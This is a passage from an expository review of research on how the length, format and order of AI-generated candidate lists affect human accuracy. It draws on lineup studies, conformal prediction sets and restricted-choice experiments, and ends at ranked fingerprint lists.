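The fourth candidate passes this test because 86 ÷ 80 (1.075) is greater than 90 ÷ 85 (1.059). The fifth fails because 90 ÷ 86 (1.047) is less than 85 ÷ 80 (1.063).

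Showing three or five candidates instead of the best number would lower accuracy by only about a point. A designer who considered coverage alone would show eight, which would lower accuracy by almost 11 points.

The best length depends heavily on how fast the pick rate falls. It would be six candidates if the rate fell by 2 points per candidate instead of 5, and two candidates if it fell by 10. A designer can measure coverage by running the AI on old cases with known answers, but measuring the pick rate takes an experiment with people.

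### What happens when lineups grow

Lineup experiments isolate the pick rate, because adding fillers doesn't change the chance that the culprit is in the lineup. Menne and colleagues ran two experiments with the film of the soccer hooligans. In the first, 1,537 people saw lineups of three or six faces, and in the second, 1,596 people saw lineups of two or five. The researchers drew the fillers for the shorter lineups at random from those in the longer ones, so the conditions differed in the number of faces, not in whose faces they were. About half the participants saw the photographs one at a time. The table gives the results for those who saw them all together, as people usually see an AI's shortlist.

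| Faces | Culprit present: picked him | Culprit present: picked a filler | Culprit present: rejected | Culprit absent: picked anyone | Culprit absent: picked the innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 16% | 35% | 42% | 18% |
| 6 | 37% | 25% | 38% | 44% | 11% |
| 2 | 55% | 9% | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 5 | 41% | 22% | 38% | 44% | 15% |

Using the two-high-threshold model, Menne and colleagues concluded that people detected the culprit less often in the larger lineups and guessed more often. Yet the larger lineups protected innocent suspects better. An innocent suspect can be picked less often even when more people guess, because the guesses are spread over more faces. Suppose 40% of witnesses guess when they see three faces and 50% guess when they see six. The chance that a witness picks the innocent suspect by guessing is then 0.40 ÷ 3 = 13% with three faces and 0.50 ÷ 6 = 8%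 with six.

A guess is also less likely to land on the culprit in a larger lineup. Based on a rough calculation from the response rates and the model's formula, weaker detection accounts for more than half of the drop from 49% to 37%, and guesses landing on other lineup members account for the rest.

According to Menne and colleagues, witnesses guess more because each added face is another chance to guess. The same should be true of each added candidate in an AI shortlist. More speculatively, they suggest that detection weakens because studying extra faces uses up attention or interferes with the witness's memory of the culprit. Code reviewers depend much less on memory, so detection may weaken less with AI shortlists.

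The main benefit of a large lineup doesn't carry over to an AI shortlist, where every wrong pick counts as an error. When the experiments are scored that way, people shown the larger lineups in the table made fewer right picks and more wrong ones, and they missed the culprit slightly more often. Since all three measures got worse, no weighting of the errors would favor the longer list unless the extra candidates also raised coverage.

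In *A meta-analysis of lineup size effects on eyewitness identification*, Juncu and Fitzgerald (2021) combined 14 experiments with 17,088 participants and found that larger lineups protect innocent suspects but also reduce identifications of culprits. They calculated that if incriminating an innocent person is ten times as bad as missing a culprit, larger lineups are better for most rates of suspect guilt, and they concluded that many jurisdictions should add fillers. Their argument depends on the protection that fillers, who are known to be innocent, provide to suspects, so it doesn't give designers a reason to lengthen an AI's list.

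The table also suggests how much extra coverage a longer list might need. Going from three faces to six cut the pick rate from 49% to 37%. If the same drop applied to people choosing among AI candidates, six candidates would need about 32% more coverage to match the accuracy of three, for example 92% instead of 70%. If three candidates already covered more than 76% of cases, showing six would lower accuracy even if they covered every case. These estimates are inferred from a memory task, and the loss may be much smaller in other tasks.

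### Smaller losses with longer lineups

In a more recent experiment, the pick rate barely fell between six and nine faces. Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, showed 1,584 undergraduates short films of thefts. The students first chose the face most like the culprit's and then said whether it was the culprit. Their overall accuracy, which counts both correct identifications and correct rejections, was 65.8% with six faces, 60.5% with nine and 56.2% with twelve. The difference between nine and twelve could be due to chance.

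When lineups grew from six to nine members, correct identifications fell from 60.7% to 59.9%, while correct rejections of culprit-absent lineups fell from 70.9% to 61.2%. Almost all of the loss of accuracy therefore came from culprit-absent lineups. If the same is true of AI-generated shortlists, an evaluation that uses only lists containing the right answer could miss most of the accuracy lost by showing more candidates.

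The loss may have been small partly because many of the added faces were not plausible choices. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated from the spread of wrong choices that the lineups of six, nine and twelve had 4.0, 5.3 and 6.6 plausible members. An extra candidate's effect on accuracy depends partly on how easily the person choosing can rule it out.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also estimated the chance that a suspect picked by a witness was guilty, at 92% for lineups of six, 93% for nine and 95% for twelve, with no significant difference. These figures don't apply to AI lists, because the researchers divided the rate of wrong picks from culprit-absent lineups by the number of faces, since only one face in a lineup would belong to a suspect. Without that division, and with equal numbers of culprit-present and culprit-absent lineups, at most 68% of all picks from six faces would be right, and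 at most 61% from nine. The true shares would be lower, because these limits leave out fillers picked when the culprit was present.

*Lineup Size and Number of Cues*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada, reports that correct identifications also fell as lineups grew from 6 to 24 people.

### Whether people become worse judges

Several earlier studies found that the number of fillers made no difference to discriminability. Akan (2018), in *The effect of lineup size on eyewitness identification accuracy*, tested 4,401 people with one film and one lineup each, and another 105 people with 60 photographs each. In both experiments, people shown a single face did worse than those shown six, but the number of fillers had no effect. Wooten and colleagues (2020), in *The number of fillers may not matter*, compared a single face with lineups of 3, 6, 9 and 12 in an experiment with 10,433 people.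 Lineups were better than a single face, but those with more than three members were no better than those with three. Larger lineups only made people less likely to pick the suspect, whether guilty or innocent.

These results seem to contradict the finding that detection weakens as lineups grow. Much of the conflict comes from differences between the two models of choosing. Under the threshold model, if correct picks fall by more than guessing would explain, detection must have weakened. Signal detection theory predicts a fall even if people are just as good at telling faces apart.

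In the experiments by Menne and colleagues, correct picks fell from 49% with three faces to 37% with six, and from 55% with two faces to 41% with five. Signal detection theory predicts larger falls, to about 34% and 36%, even if people remain equally able to tell the culprit from the other faces. This calculation assumes that people pick the face that makes the strongest impression if it exceeds a threshold, which is set for each lineup size to match how often they picked anyone when the culprit was absent. It ignores the fact that suspects stood out slightly from the fillers, but it shows that the results can be explained without assuming that people became worse judges.

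*Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (2020) distinguishes underlying discriminability, which concerns the strength of a witness's memory, from empirical discriminability, which concerns how many correct identifications a procedure yields at a given rate of false ones. In its simulations, smaller lineups had better empirical discriminability than larger ones even though underlying discriminability was the same. Rotello and Chen, by contrast, found almost no difference between one face and six in their simulations.

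The drop in the pick rate matters to someone designing a shortlist whichever model is right, but the remedy depends on the cause. If longer lists tire or confuse people, breaks or a clearer layout might restore the lost accuracy. If accuracy falls because a longer list gives more wrong candidates a chance to look best, people need either fewer candidates or better evidence about each one.

A shorter list can also be combined with instructions. Therre, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions*, again found better detection with three faces than with six. They then told some people who saw three faces that the culprit was unlikely to be there. This group identified the culprit more often than people who saw six faces and received neutral instructions, and picked the innocent suspect about equally often. The instruction thus offset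 the main drawback of a shorter list, which is that people pick the innocent suspect more often.

### Choosing among AI-generated designs

Experiments with AI-generated candidates avoid the need to generalize from studies of witnesses' memories. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students at an American university to choose the best drone from 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated designs. Of the students, 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 came from an engineering course. The designs came from a collection published in 2023.

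Each student solved all three problems in three formats: with 3D images of the drones, with performance data, and with both. A choice counted as correct if the drone had the best combined score for hover time, two measures of lift, and cost, all weighted equally. The table gives the percentage of correct choices and the percentage expected from random guessing.

| Format | 2 designs | 8 designs | 16 designs |
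|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 10.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Data only | 96.9 | 47.5 | 41.3 |
| Images and data | 63.8 | 30.0 | 24.4 |
| All formats | 57.1 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the longer lists exceeded what people can hold in working memory, and they recommend limiting the number of designs on screen. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. Each list size came with a different design problem and a different set of drones, so the problems may have differed in difficulty for reasons other than list size. The researchers note that they did not vary list size as a main factor.

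Part of the drop in accuracy may reflect disagreement about priorities. With two designs, the correct one could hover twice as long as the other and lift nearly twice as much, and it cost less, so anyone who saw the data could hardly miss it. With 16, the correct design had the longest hover time and the greatest lift, but it cost $1,584, more than twice as much as some of the others. A student who cared more about cost could reasonably choose another drone and still be marked wrong.

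Students' accuracy fell as the list grew, but they were not choosing more randomly. Across all formats, they did only slightly better than chance with two designs, about twice as well as chance with eight, and three and a half times as well with 16.

The evidence is clearest on format, because the same students judged the same designs in every format. Adding images to the data lowered accuracy at every list size, as many students switched from odd-looking drones to conventional, symmetrical ones. Students choosing from 16 designs with data alone were right more often than students choosing from 8 with both data and images, so removing the images helped more than halving the list would have, at least by the researchers' scoring. The images may have shown real drawbacks that the simulator missed, in which case some of these "errors" were sound judgments.

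### When reading the list takes effort

The only drawback of a longer list considered so far is lower accuracy. But a longer list also takes more time and effort to read, and people can often manage with a shorter one if they tell the AI more about what they want. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this trade-off for a shopper with an AI assistant.

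In their model, each product has d features, and its value to the shopper depends on how well those features match the shopper's taste. A perfect match is worth 1, and a product chosen at random is worth 0 on average. The interaction has three steps:

1. The shopper sends the AI a message describing their taste. A more precise message takes more effort.
2. The AI works out which tastes would fit the message and draws k products at random to suit them.
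3. The shopper studies the list and takes the best product on it.

The shopper's payoff is

value of the best product shown − λₛ × ln k − λ꜀ × information in the message.

Here λₛ is the cost of searching the list and λ꜀ is the cost of communicating. The information in the message is how much it narrows the AI's beliefs about the shopper's taste.

When a shopper has said less about what they want, the list must cater to more varied tastes. For products with many features, Dong and colleagues prove that the best list gets longer as it becomes harder for the shopper to communicate their preferences, and shorter as it becomes harder to search. The best length can grow exponentially with the number of features, because each feature the shopper leaves open multiplies the combinations the list should include.

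If the shopper says nothing at all, the best length is approximately

k = e^(αd), where α = ½ ln(½ + √(¼ + 1/c²)) and c = d × λₛ.

Suppose a product has 15 features and doubling the list adds effort for the shopper equal to about 5% of the value of a perfect match (c = 1). The formula then gives a best length of about 36 products. At 9% (c = 2), the best length is about four, and at 14% (c = 3) it is about two. A modest change in the effort of judging each candidate can therefore change the best length about tenfold.

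When users can describe their taste easily enough, the best list has one product. Dong and colleagues give the example of long AI-written research reports. Reading several would take so much work that the user does better to write a careful request and get one report.

These results depend on how the AI chooses the products. Dong and colleagues also consider an AI that can give the message more weight than random drawing would. With many features, the best policy is then for the shopper to send a precise message and get one product if communicating takes less effort than searching, or to send no message and get a list if searching takes less effort.

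Two of the model's assumptions favor long lists. The shopper always recognizes the best product shown, so the model has no equivalent of a falling pick rate. Search effort also grows with the logarithm of k, so going from 8 candidates to 16 adds no more effort than going from 1 to 2. But a reviewer who has to read every patch needs far longer for eight more patches than for one more. The model is therefore more useful for showing what the best length depends on than for calculating a list length for code review or diagnosis.

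### Choice overload

In the model by Dong and colleagues, an extra product can add effort but never leads to a worse choice. Researchers who study choice overload test whether too many options can make people less satisfied with their choice or less willing to choose at all. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. Results varied widely between experiments, and in some, people benefited from more options.

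Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) later tried to explain this variation in *Choice Overload: A Conceptual Review and Meta-Analysis*. They analyzed 99 results and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: a difficult decision, a complex set of options, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a wish to choose with little effort. Someone reviewing several long AI answers under time pressure could face most of these conditions.

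Long lists could still do harm when there is a right answer, even if their average effect is near zero in this research, which mostly concerns preferences, such as which chocolate or jam to buy. A shopper who overlooks their favorite jam may find another that is almost as good, especially in a wider selection, but a doctor who overlooks the right diagnosis can't make up for it by choosing a similar one.

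The two kinds of task also need different measures of success. Satisfaction is a reasonable measure when someone buys jam for themselves, but a reviewer can be satisfied with a faulty patch. Reviewers can also choose correctly less often without feeling overloaded, since each added candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to look best. Asking them whether a list felt too long therefore can't replace checking how often they chose correctly.

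## Letting list length follow the AI's uncertainty

An AI can show a prediction set, a list of labels that gets longer when the AI is less certain. It might show one label for a clear photograph and six for a blurred one. These sets can be shorter on average than fixed-length lists with the same coverage, and shorter lists should raise the pick rate.

### How conformal prediction sets the length

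The usual way to build these sets is conformal prediction. It requires an AI that gives every possible label a probability, and a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers that the AI did not see in training. Suppose an AI classifies photographs of skin conditions. Its designers have 99 calibration cases and want the sets to contain the right label 90% of the time.

1. For each calibration case, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the AI gave to the right label. If the AI gave it 92%, the score is 0.08.
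2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new photograph, the system shows every label that scores 0.85 or less. Here, that means every condition to which the AI gives a probability of at least 15%.

| Photograph | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | All others | Set shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 3% | 2% | 1% | Eczema |
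| Ambiguous | 46% | 31% | 17% | 6% | Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm |

In general, the threshold's position in the sorted list is the number of calibration cases plus one, multiplied by the target coverage and rounded up. Here that is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. With only 99 cases, the system would have to show every label to meet a target above 99%.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new case and the 99 calibration cases all come from the same source, the score of the new case's right label is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, it can't exceed the threshold, so the set contains the right label. The argument doesn't depend on the AI being accurate. A poor AI gives right labels low probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the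 sets longer.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many new cases and many possible calibration sets. A single calibration set can be unrepresentative. With 99 calibration cases, a system's actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about 0.3.

The guarantee applies to the average across cases, not to any single case. If four-fifths of cases are easy and have 95% coverage, and the rest are hard and have 70%, the average is still 90%. A doctor who reads "90%" beside a hard case will be overconfident. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe the sets as "personalized", a mistake people also make with confidence intervals. Designers can aim for 90% coverage within each of several groups of patients, but this takes more calibration data.

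The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration cases, for example because a clinic has bought a different camera. It doesn't restrict which wrong labels appear beside the right one, either. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts chose. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

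Coverage has a further limit when an AI system writes its own candidates, because it may not produce a correct one. A classifier doesn't have this problem because it scores every possible label. If only 80% of an AI's pools of patches contain a working patch, no threshold can raise coverage above 80%.

### Variable sets against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues compared conformal sets with fixed lists in a randomized trial (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). They recruited 450 people online, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, to identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Participants saw no suggestions, the AI's three most likely labels, or a conformal set.

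The researchers calibrated the sets to contain the right answer as often as the three-label lists did, and told participants how often that was. They did not reveal the AI's ranking or probabilities, and participants could choose labels the AI had not suggested.

| Task | AI's first pick right | Coverage of three labels | Coverage of conformal sets | Average set length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
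| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given lists of three, and the differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people given conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those given lists of three. They did not consistently answer faster.

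Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain both to the shorter sets and to the information that a set's length gives about the AI's uncertainty. The trial can't separate the two effects. In a follow-up on the emotion task, with the same target coverage but sets averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Accuracy at each set length was about the same as before, and the main change was that fewer sets had only one label. Much of the benefit may therefore come from cases where the AI is confident enough to show a single answer.

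A second follow-up supports the same conclusion. The researchers compared the object classifier with a weaker one whose first pick was right only 61.1% of the time. The better classifier helped people with conformal sets much more than people with lists of three, because more of the conformal sets had a single label, while the fixed lists still had three.

Beating the AI's first pick was harder. On the emotion task, the break-even pick rate was 73% (67.2 ÷ 91.8). Participants' pick rate was at most 64%, assuming all their correct answers came from the sets. The AI alone was also more accurate than people with sets on the name task. On the object task, people beat the AI without help and did even better with the sets, which is a joint gain.

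### Unfamiliar images and very long sets

Sets can become much longer when there are more labels to choose from. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 labels. Its 600 participants each labeled 16 images. Four were ordinary photographs, and the researchers had distorted the other 12 with effects such as blur, snow or frost, so that they no longer resembled the calibration images. Participants worked without AI or saw the AI's first pick, its top ten, or a conformal set with a 95% target. They could search the full list of labels whatever the AI showed.

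The sets helped most on distorted images that were hard for the AI. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers on those images, which the researchers divided into two groups by set length.

| Average set length | No AI | First pick | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 45.1 |
| 91 labels | 52.2 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 51.1 |

Compared with working alone, the sets nearly doubled accuracy in the first group and made no difference in the second. Zhang and colleagues call the first group's sets "smaller", though 30 labels is a long list by most standards. On easy distorted images, people were right 79.5% of the time with conformal sets, 85.7% with the top ten and 89.6% with only the first pick. On ordinary images, the sets were at best slightly better than the other displays.

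These results don't show that variable length itself helped. For the hard distorted images, the conformal sets contained the right label 90% of the time, whereas the top ten contained it 60% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. A fixed list of 30 or 90 labels might have worked just as well. People also had difficulty finding the right label in such long sets. When it was there, they chose it at most 50% of the time in the first group and 57% in the second.

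Each group in the table contained only ten images. People without AI did more than twice as well on the second group as on the first, so the second group was easier for people even though the AI was less certain about it. The two rows therefore can't show how a longer set affects accuracy.

### Separating length from difficulty

People and AI systems usually find the same cases hard. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, even participants who saw no suggestions did worse on cases that would have received long sets. Long sets will therefore be associated with more mistakes even if their length does no harm.

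Suppose people are right about 90% of easy photographs and 60% of hard ones, however many labels they see. If easy photographs get two labels and hard ones get six, longer sets will appear to lower accuracy by 30 percentage points. Shortening the sets for hard photographs would make those sets less likely to include the correct label, without making people more accurate.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, addressed this problem by showing each of 1,200 noisy photographs with every set of labels it could receive. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories. Raising the threshold adds labels in the order the AI ranks them, so a photograph has only 16 possible sets: the top label, the top two, and so on up to all 16. Different participants saw the same photograph with short and long sets, so set length did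 not depend on the photograph's difficulty. The 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices, about ten for each combination of photograph and set.

When the set contained the right label, people were more accurate with shorter sets, except on easy photographs, which they nearly always got right anyway. Some of the confounding may remain in this result. The researchers had too few choices per combination (ten) to analyze each photograph separately, so they grouped photographs of similar difficulty. They also left out sets that lacked the right label, so a photograph whose right label the AI ranked fifth counts only toward the results for sets of five or more labels.

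### Forbidding answers outside the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also compared two rules for using the sets. The strict rule required participants to choose a label from the set. The lenient rule added an "Other" option that let them choose any of the remaining labels.

The lenient version might seem better, since it gives people a way out when the set lacks the right label. But participants were more accurate under the strict version at every coverage level that gave competitive results. The strict rule wins if

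coverage × (strict pick rate − lenient pick rate) > (1 − coverage) × rescue rate,

where the rescue rate is how often people find the right answer when the set lacks it. Suppose coverage is 95% and the rescue rate is 40%. Freedom to leave the set then adds 2 percentage points of accuracy. If it also tempts people away from right answers in the set, so that the pick rate falls from 90% to 87%, it costs almost 3.

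Under the lenient rule, participants found right answers outside the set less often than they missed right answers inside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer this as the explanation, but it is only partial evidence, and less convincing than the direct comparison of accuracy, because people would have made some of those mistakes under the strict rule too.

The strict rule, under which people can choose only from the list, works well only if the list usually contains the right answer. On the hardest distorted images in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the AI's top ten contained the right label only 20% of the time, so a strict rule would have capped people's accuracy at that level. People who saw the top ten were right 30.1% of the time because they could search for other labels.

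Even with high coverage, the strict rule leads some people to choose wrongly when they would have been right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and shows how to estimate it before anyone uses the system. The paper assumes that a person who can find the right answer among all the labels can also find it in any set that contains it. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the set omits the right answer and the person would have found it alone. If coverage is 95% and unaided people are right in 40% of the other 5% of cases, the strict rule does harm in 2% of all cases.

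No experiment can verify that assumption, because nobody can see the same case for the first time both with and without a set. A weaker assumption, that shorter sets containing the right answer help on average, can be tested but gives only a range. In the same example, if unaided people are right in 76% of all cases, the range runs from 2% to 23%. Data from two experiments with people showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a designer who sets a low limit on harm may have to accept less accurate choices overall.

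### Choosing the threshold from people's answers

A 90% target is only a convention. The best threshold is the one at which people choose most accurately, and finding it requires data on their choices. The experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 120 calibration photographs, which gives 120 possible thresholds. Testing each one separately would require a lot of answers.

Their method learns about many thresholds from each answer. It assumes that someone who picks the right label from a set of six would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it, and that someone who misses it among six would also have missed it in a larger set. One answer at the middle threshold therefore implies the result at half or more of the others, and about seven answers provide a result for all 120 thresholds. The method repeats this process, dropping thresholds that are clearly worse. When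 the researchers scrambled the data for every photograph to violate the assumption, the threshold the method chose gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

### The wildfire experiment

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the strict rule to a series of linked decisions. They had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game ten times each, on a grid of 100 forest tiles. On each turn, the player chose one burning tile to put out, and the fire then spread at random to some of the neighboring healthy tiles. The final score was the number of healthy tiles left.

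An AI trained on the game gave each burning tile a value between 0 and 1, with 1 for the best choice. The system let the player choose only tiles whose value was within ε of the best. With an ε of 0.1, values of 1.00, 0.95, 0.70 and 0 would give the player two tiles to choose from, while values of 1.00, 0.97, 0.94 and 0 would give three. The length of the list thus depends on how clearly the AI prefers one tile. Unlike conformal sets, these lists carry no coverage guarantee.

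With the best value of ε, around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone. It was also 2.31% higher than the AI's, a statistically significant difference. The reward was based on how many tiles caught fire, so the first figure means that roughly 30% fewer tiles burned. The players achieved this joint gain even though the AI played far better than unaided people. In the same situation, the doctors in the diagnosis trials did worse than the AI alone.

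The 2% margin may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the best ε using the same games they used to measure the gain. But players also beat the AI at several other values of ε, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting.

At ε = 0 the player must follow the AI, and at ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile. If the designers can find the best ε, a player using the shortlists should therefore do at least as well on average as either the AI or the player alone.

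To find it, Straitouri and colleagues use an algorithm that gradually zooms in on the best values:

1. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75, over several games.
2. It drops any interval whose average reward falls too far below the best one.
3. It splits the remaining intervals in half and tests their midpoints over more games, with a stricter limit for dropping them.
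4. It repeats this until it has used up its budget of games, then returns the midpoint with the highest average reward.

This works only if nearby values of ε give similar results. Otherwise, a bad result at a midpoint could cause the system to miss a good value close to it. To keep nearby results similar, the system adds a small random bonus to the value of every tile except the best, so a tile's chance of appearing on the list rises gradually with ε. Without the bonus, a tiny increase in ε could add the same tile every time a particular situation arose.

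The researchers tested the algorithm by repeatedly sampling from results they had already collected. The algorithm came closer to the best ε than a simpler method that divided the same number of games equally among 100 values. The run they illustrate used 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played, so tuning a system this way could be expensive when every test requires a person.

### Whether coverage tells people how to decide

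Hullman and colleagues object that a coverage guarantee doesn't determine how a person should use a set. With a reliable probability for each label, a person can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. But a set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely, so people can use it in several reasonable ways.

One of their examples has three possible states, A, B and C, with initial probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage that contains B and C. Suppose these states are diseases, and a doctor has to choose between a treatment for B and a treatment for C. Giving B's treatment to a patient with C does 1.5 times as much damage as the reverse, and neither treatment helps a patient with A.

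| How the doctor uses the set | Probability of B | Probability of C | Treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescales the initial probabilities to fit the set | 63% | 32% | For B |
| Treats both members as equally likely | 50% | 50% | For C |
| Avoids the worst possible outcome | Not used | Not used | For C |

The same set and the same guarantee lead to different treatments. Hullman and colleagues also point out that an expert may know things the AI doesn't, such as what a patient said in conversation. Coverage calculated from the AI's information alone may then be wrong given what the expert knows.

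The experiments on restricted choice provide a partial answer. When people must choose from the set, they don't have to work out how far to trust it. The set doesn't rank its options, so people use their own view of the case to pick the one that looks best. The designers choose the threshold that produces the best choices, which means they adjust the coverage themselves and people don't have to interpret it.

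That answer is strongest when all mistakes are equally bad. In the treatment example, the most likely disease may not be the safest one to treat. The wildfire system could take the severity of mistakes into account because it maximized a reward instead of accuracy, but its designers had to define that reward in advance. Hullman and colleagues also warn that settings found by trial and error may stop working when the task or the people change. The two experiments on restricted choice each used a single task and online participants who were not specialists, so they provide little evidence that their settings would work for other tasks or people.

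Another response is to derive the best decision rule mathematically. Hullman and colleagues describe a result by Kiyani and coauthors for people who know only the set and its coverage and want to protect themselves against bad outcomes. Such people should choose the action whose worst result, across the labels in the set, is least bad. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best rule for using sets together with the best sets for that rule, again guarding against the worst case the coverage allows. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the theory to decisions that affect the outcome, as when a patient's recovery depends on which treatment the doctor chooses. These results are rules for a cautious person to follow, and they don't establish whether people shown a set would follow them.

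### Adding the person's own list, or showing nothing

In all of these experiments, the AI draws up the set without the person's input. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) starts from a set the person proposes and combines it with the AI's information to form the final set, with safeguards against discarding correct answers the person already had. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the idea to several rounds of exchange. This approach could help experts who have information the AI lacks, since their candidates can stay on the list even if the AI assigns them a low probability.

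Zhang and colleagues' results for hard images with very long sets suggest that showing no suggestions may sometimes be best. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this choice case by case. It estimates how often people would be wrong with and without the AI's help, and shows the help only where it should reduce errors. If there is a limit on how often it can show help, it picks the cases with the largest expected benefit. On benchmark data, this did better than always showing the help or never showing it.

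In two experiments, letting the system decide when to show help worked as well as or better than letting participants decide, depending on the task. Participants seemed less willing to follow advice that appeared automatically than advice they had requested, which may have reduced the benefit of showing help automatically.

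## Order, ranks and scores

In the trial of prediction sets by Cresswell and colleagues, participants couldn't see how the AI had ranked the labels. Many systems do show this. A fingerprint database lists its candidates from most to least similar, and a face recognition system may print a score beside each photograph. A display can reveal three separate things about a candidate:

- its position on the screen, which carries no information if the order is random
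- its place in an order that the person knows to be the AI's ranking
- an explicit score or recommendation, such as "98 out of 100" or "same person"

Designers need to distinguish the effects of order, ranks and scores because a remedy for one may not remove another. For example, shuffling a list hides the AI's ranking, but some candidate still comes first, so order may still affect the choice.

### Position alone

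Police lineups show the effect of position by itself, because nobody has ranked the faces. In *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection* (2024), Mayer, Bell and colleagues used the film of the soccer hooligans and arranged the six members of every lineup at random. In their first experiment, 2,586 people saw all six photographs together in a row. In the second, 2,581 people saw them one at a time and answered yes or no to each. The table shows the number of picks at each position. Wrong picks include fillers and innocent suspects.

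| Position | In a row: right picks | In a row: wrong picks | One at a time: right picks | One at a time: wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 741 | 227 | 492 |
| 2 | 290 | 577 | 194 | 401 |
| 3 | 275 | 569 | 151 | 334 |
| 4 | 242 | 553 | 161 | 344 |
| 5 | 285 | 510 | 136 | 296 |
| 6 | 289 | 587 | 119 | 289 |

When people saw the photographs in a row, they chose the first position 1,054 times and no other position more than 876 times. When they saw the photographs one at a time, they chose the first position 719 times and no other position more than 595 times.

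In the first experiment, position 1 received 33% more wrong picks than the average of the other positions, but only 13% more right picks. This would be expected if position affects guessing but not recognition, since people who recognize the culprit pick him wherever he stands. Mayer and colleagues tested this with the two-high-threshold model. A version with equal detection at every position fit the data about as well as one that let detection vary, but one with equal guessing at every position fit much worse. People also missed the culprit about equally often wherever he stood.

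The second experiment led to the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. From the first position to the last, right picks fell by 48% and wrong picks by 41%. If only guessing had changed, right picks should have fallen by a smaller percentage than wrong picks. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, and data selection may have contributed to it. Participants could say yes to several faces, but the analysis kept only lineups with at most one pick, about 60% of the total. If someone guessed at an early face and then recognized the culprit near the end, they made two picks, so the analysis excluded that lineup.

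Position has a modest effect on accuracy. If the culprit stood in each position equally often, people who saw the photographs in a row identified him about 36% of the time when he was first and 32% when he was elsewhere. With a random order, this position bias doesn't change the average pick rate. A guess then has a 1 in 6 chance of being right whichever position people favor.

Police know which lineup member is the suspect, so they can choose the suspect's position instead of randomizing it. In one survey that Mayer and colleagues cite, more than 80% of officers reported usually placing the suspect in the middle. An AI can't identify which of its candidates is right, so it can't deliberately keep that one out of a favored position.

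Position seems to matter more when people have less to go on. In *Line-Up Image Position in Simultaneous and Sequential Line-Ups*, Nyman, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) had 1,588 people aged 6 to 77 look at live strangers standing 5 to 110 meters away and view a lineup after each one. When the photographs appeared one at a time, participants of all ages chose the first one more often the farther away the stranger had stood. By analogy, the order of four patches should matter little to a reviewer who can test them and more to one who can't tell them apart.

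The favored position also depends on the layout. With photographs in two rows, Nyman and colleagues found a weak preference for the top row. Earlier studies they review had found a preference for the top or bottom row, avoidance of the edges, or no effect. Designers can't assume that the first candidate will always benefit. People who compare two AI answers to produce preference labels may also favor one position.

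### Ranked fingerprint lists

Fingerprint examiners work with lists whose order carries information. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a crime-scene print with a database and returns the closest candidates, most similar first. An examiner then decides whether any of them comes from the same finger.

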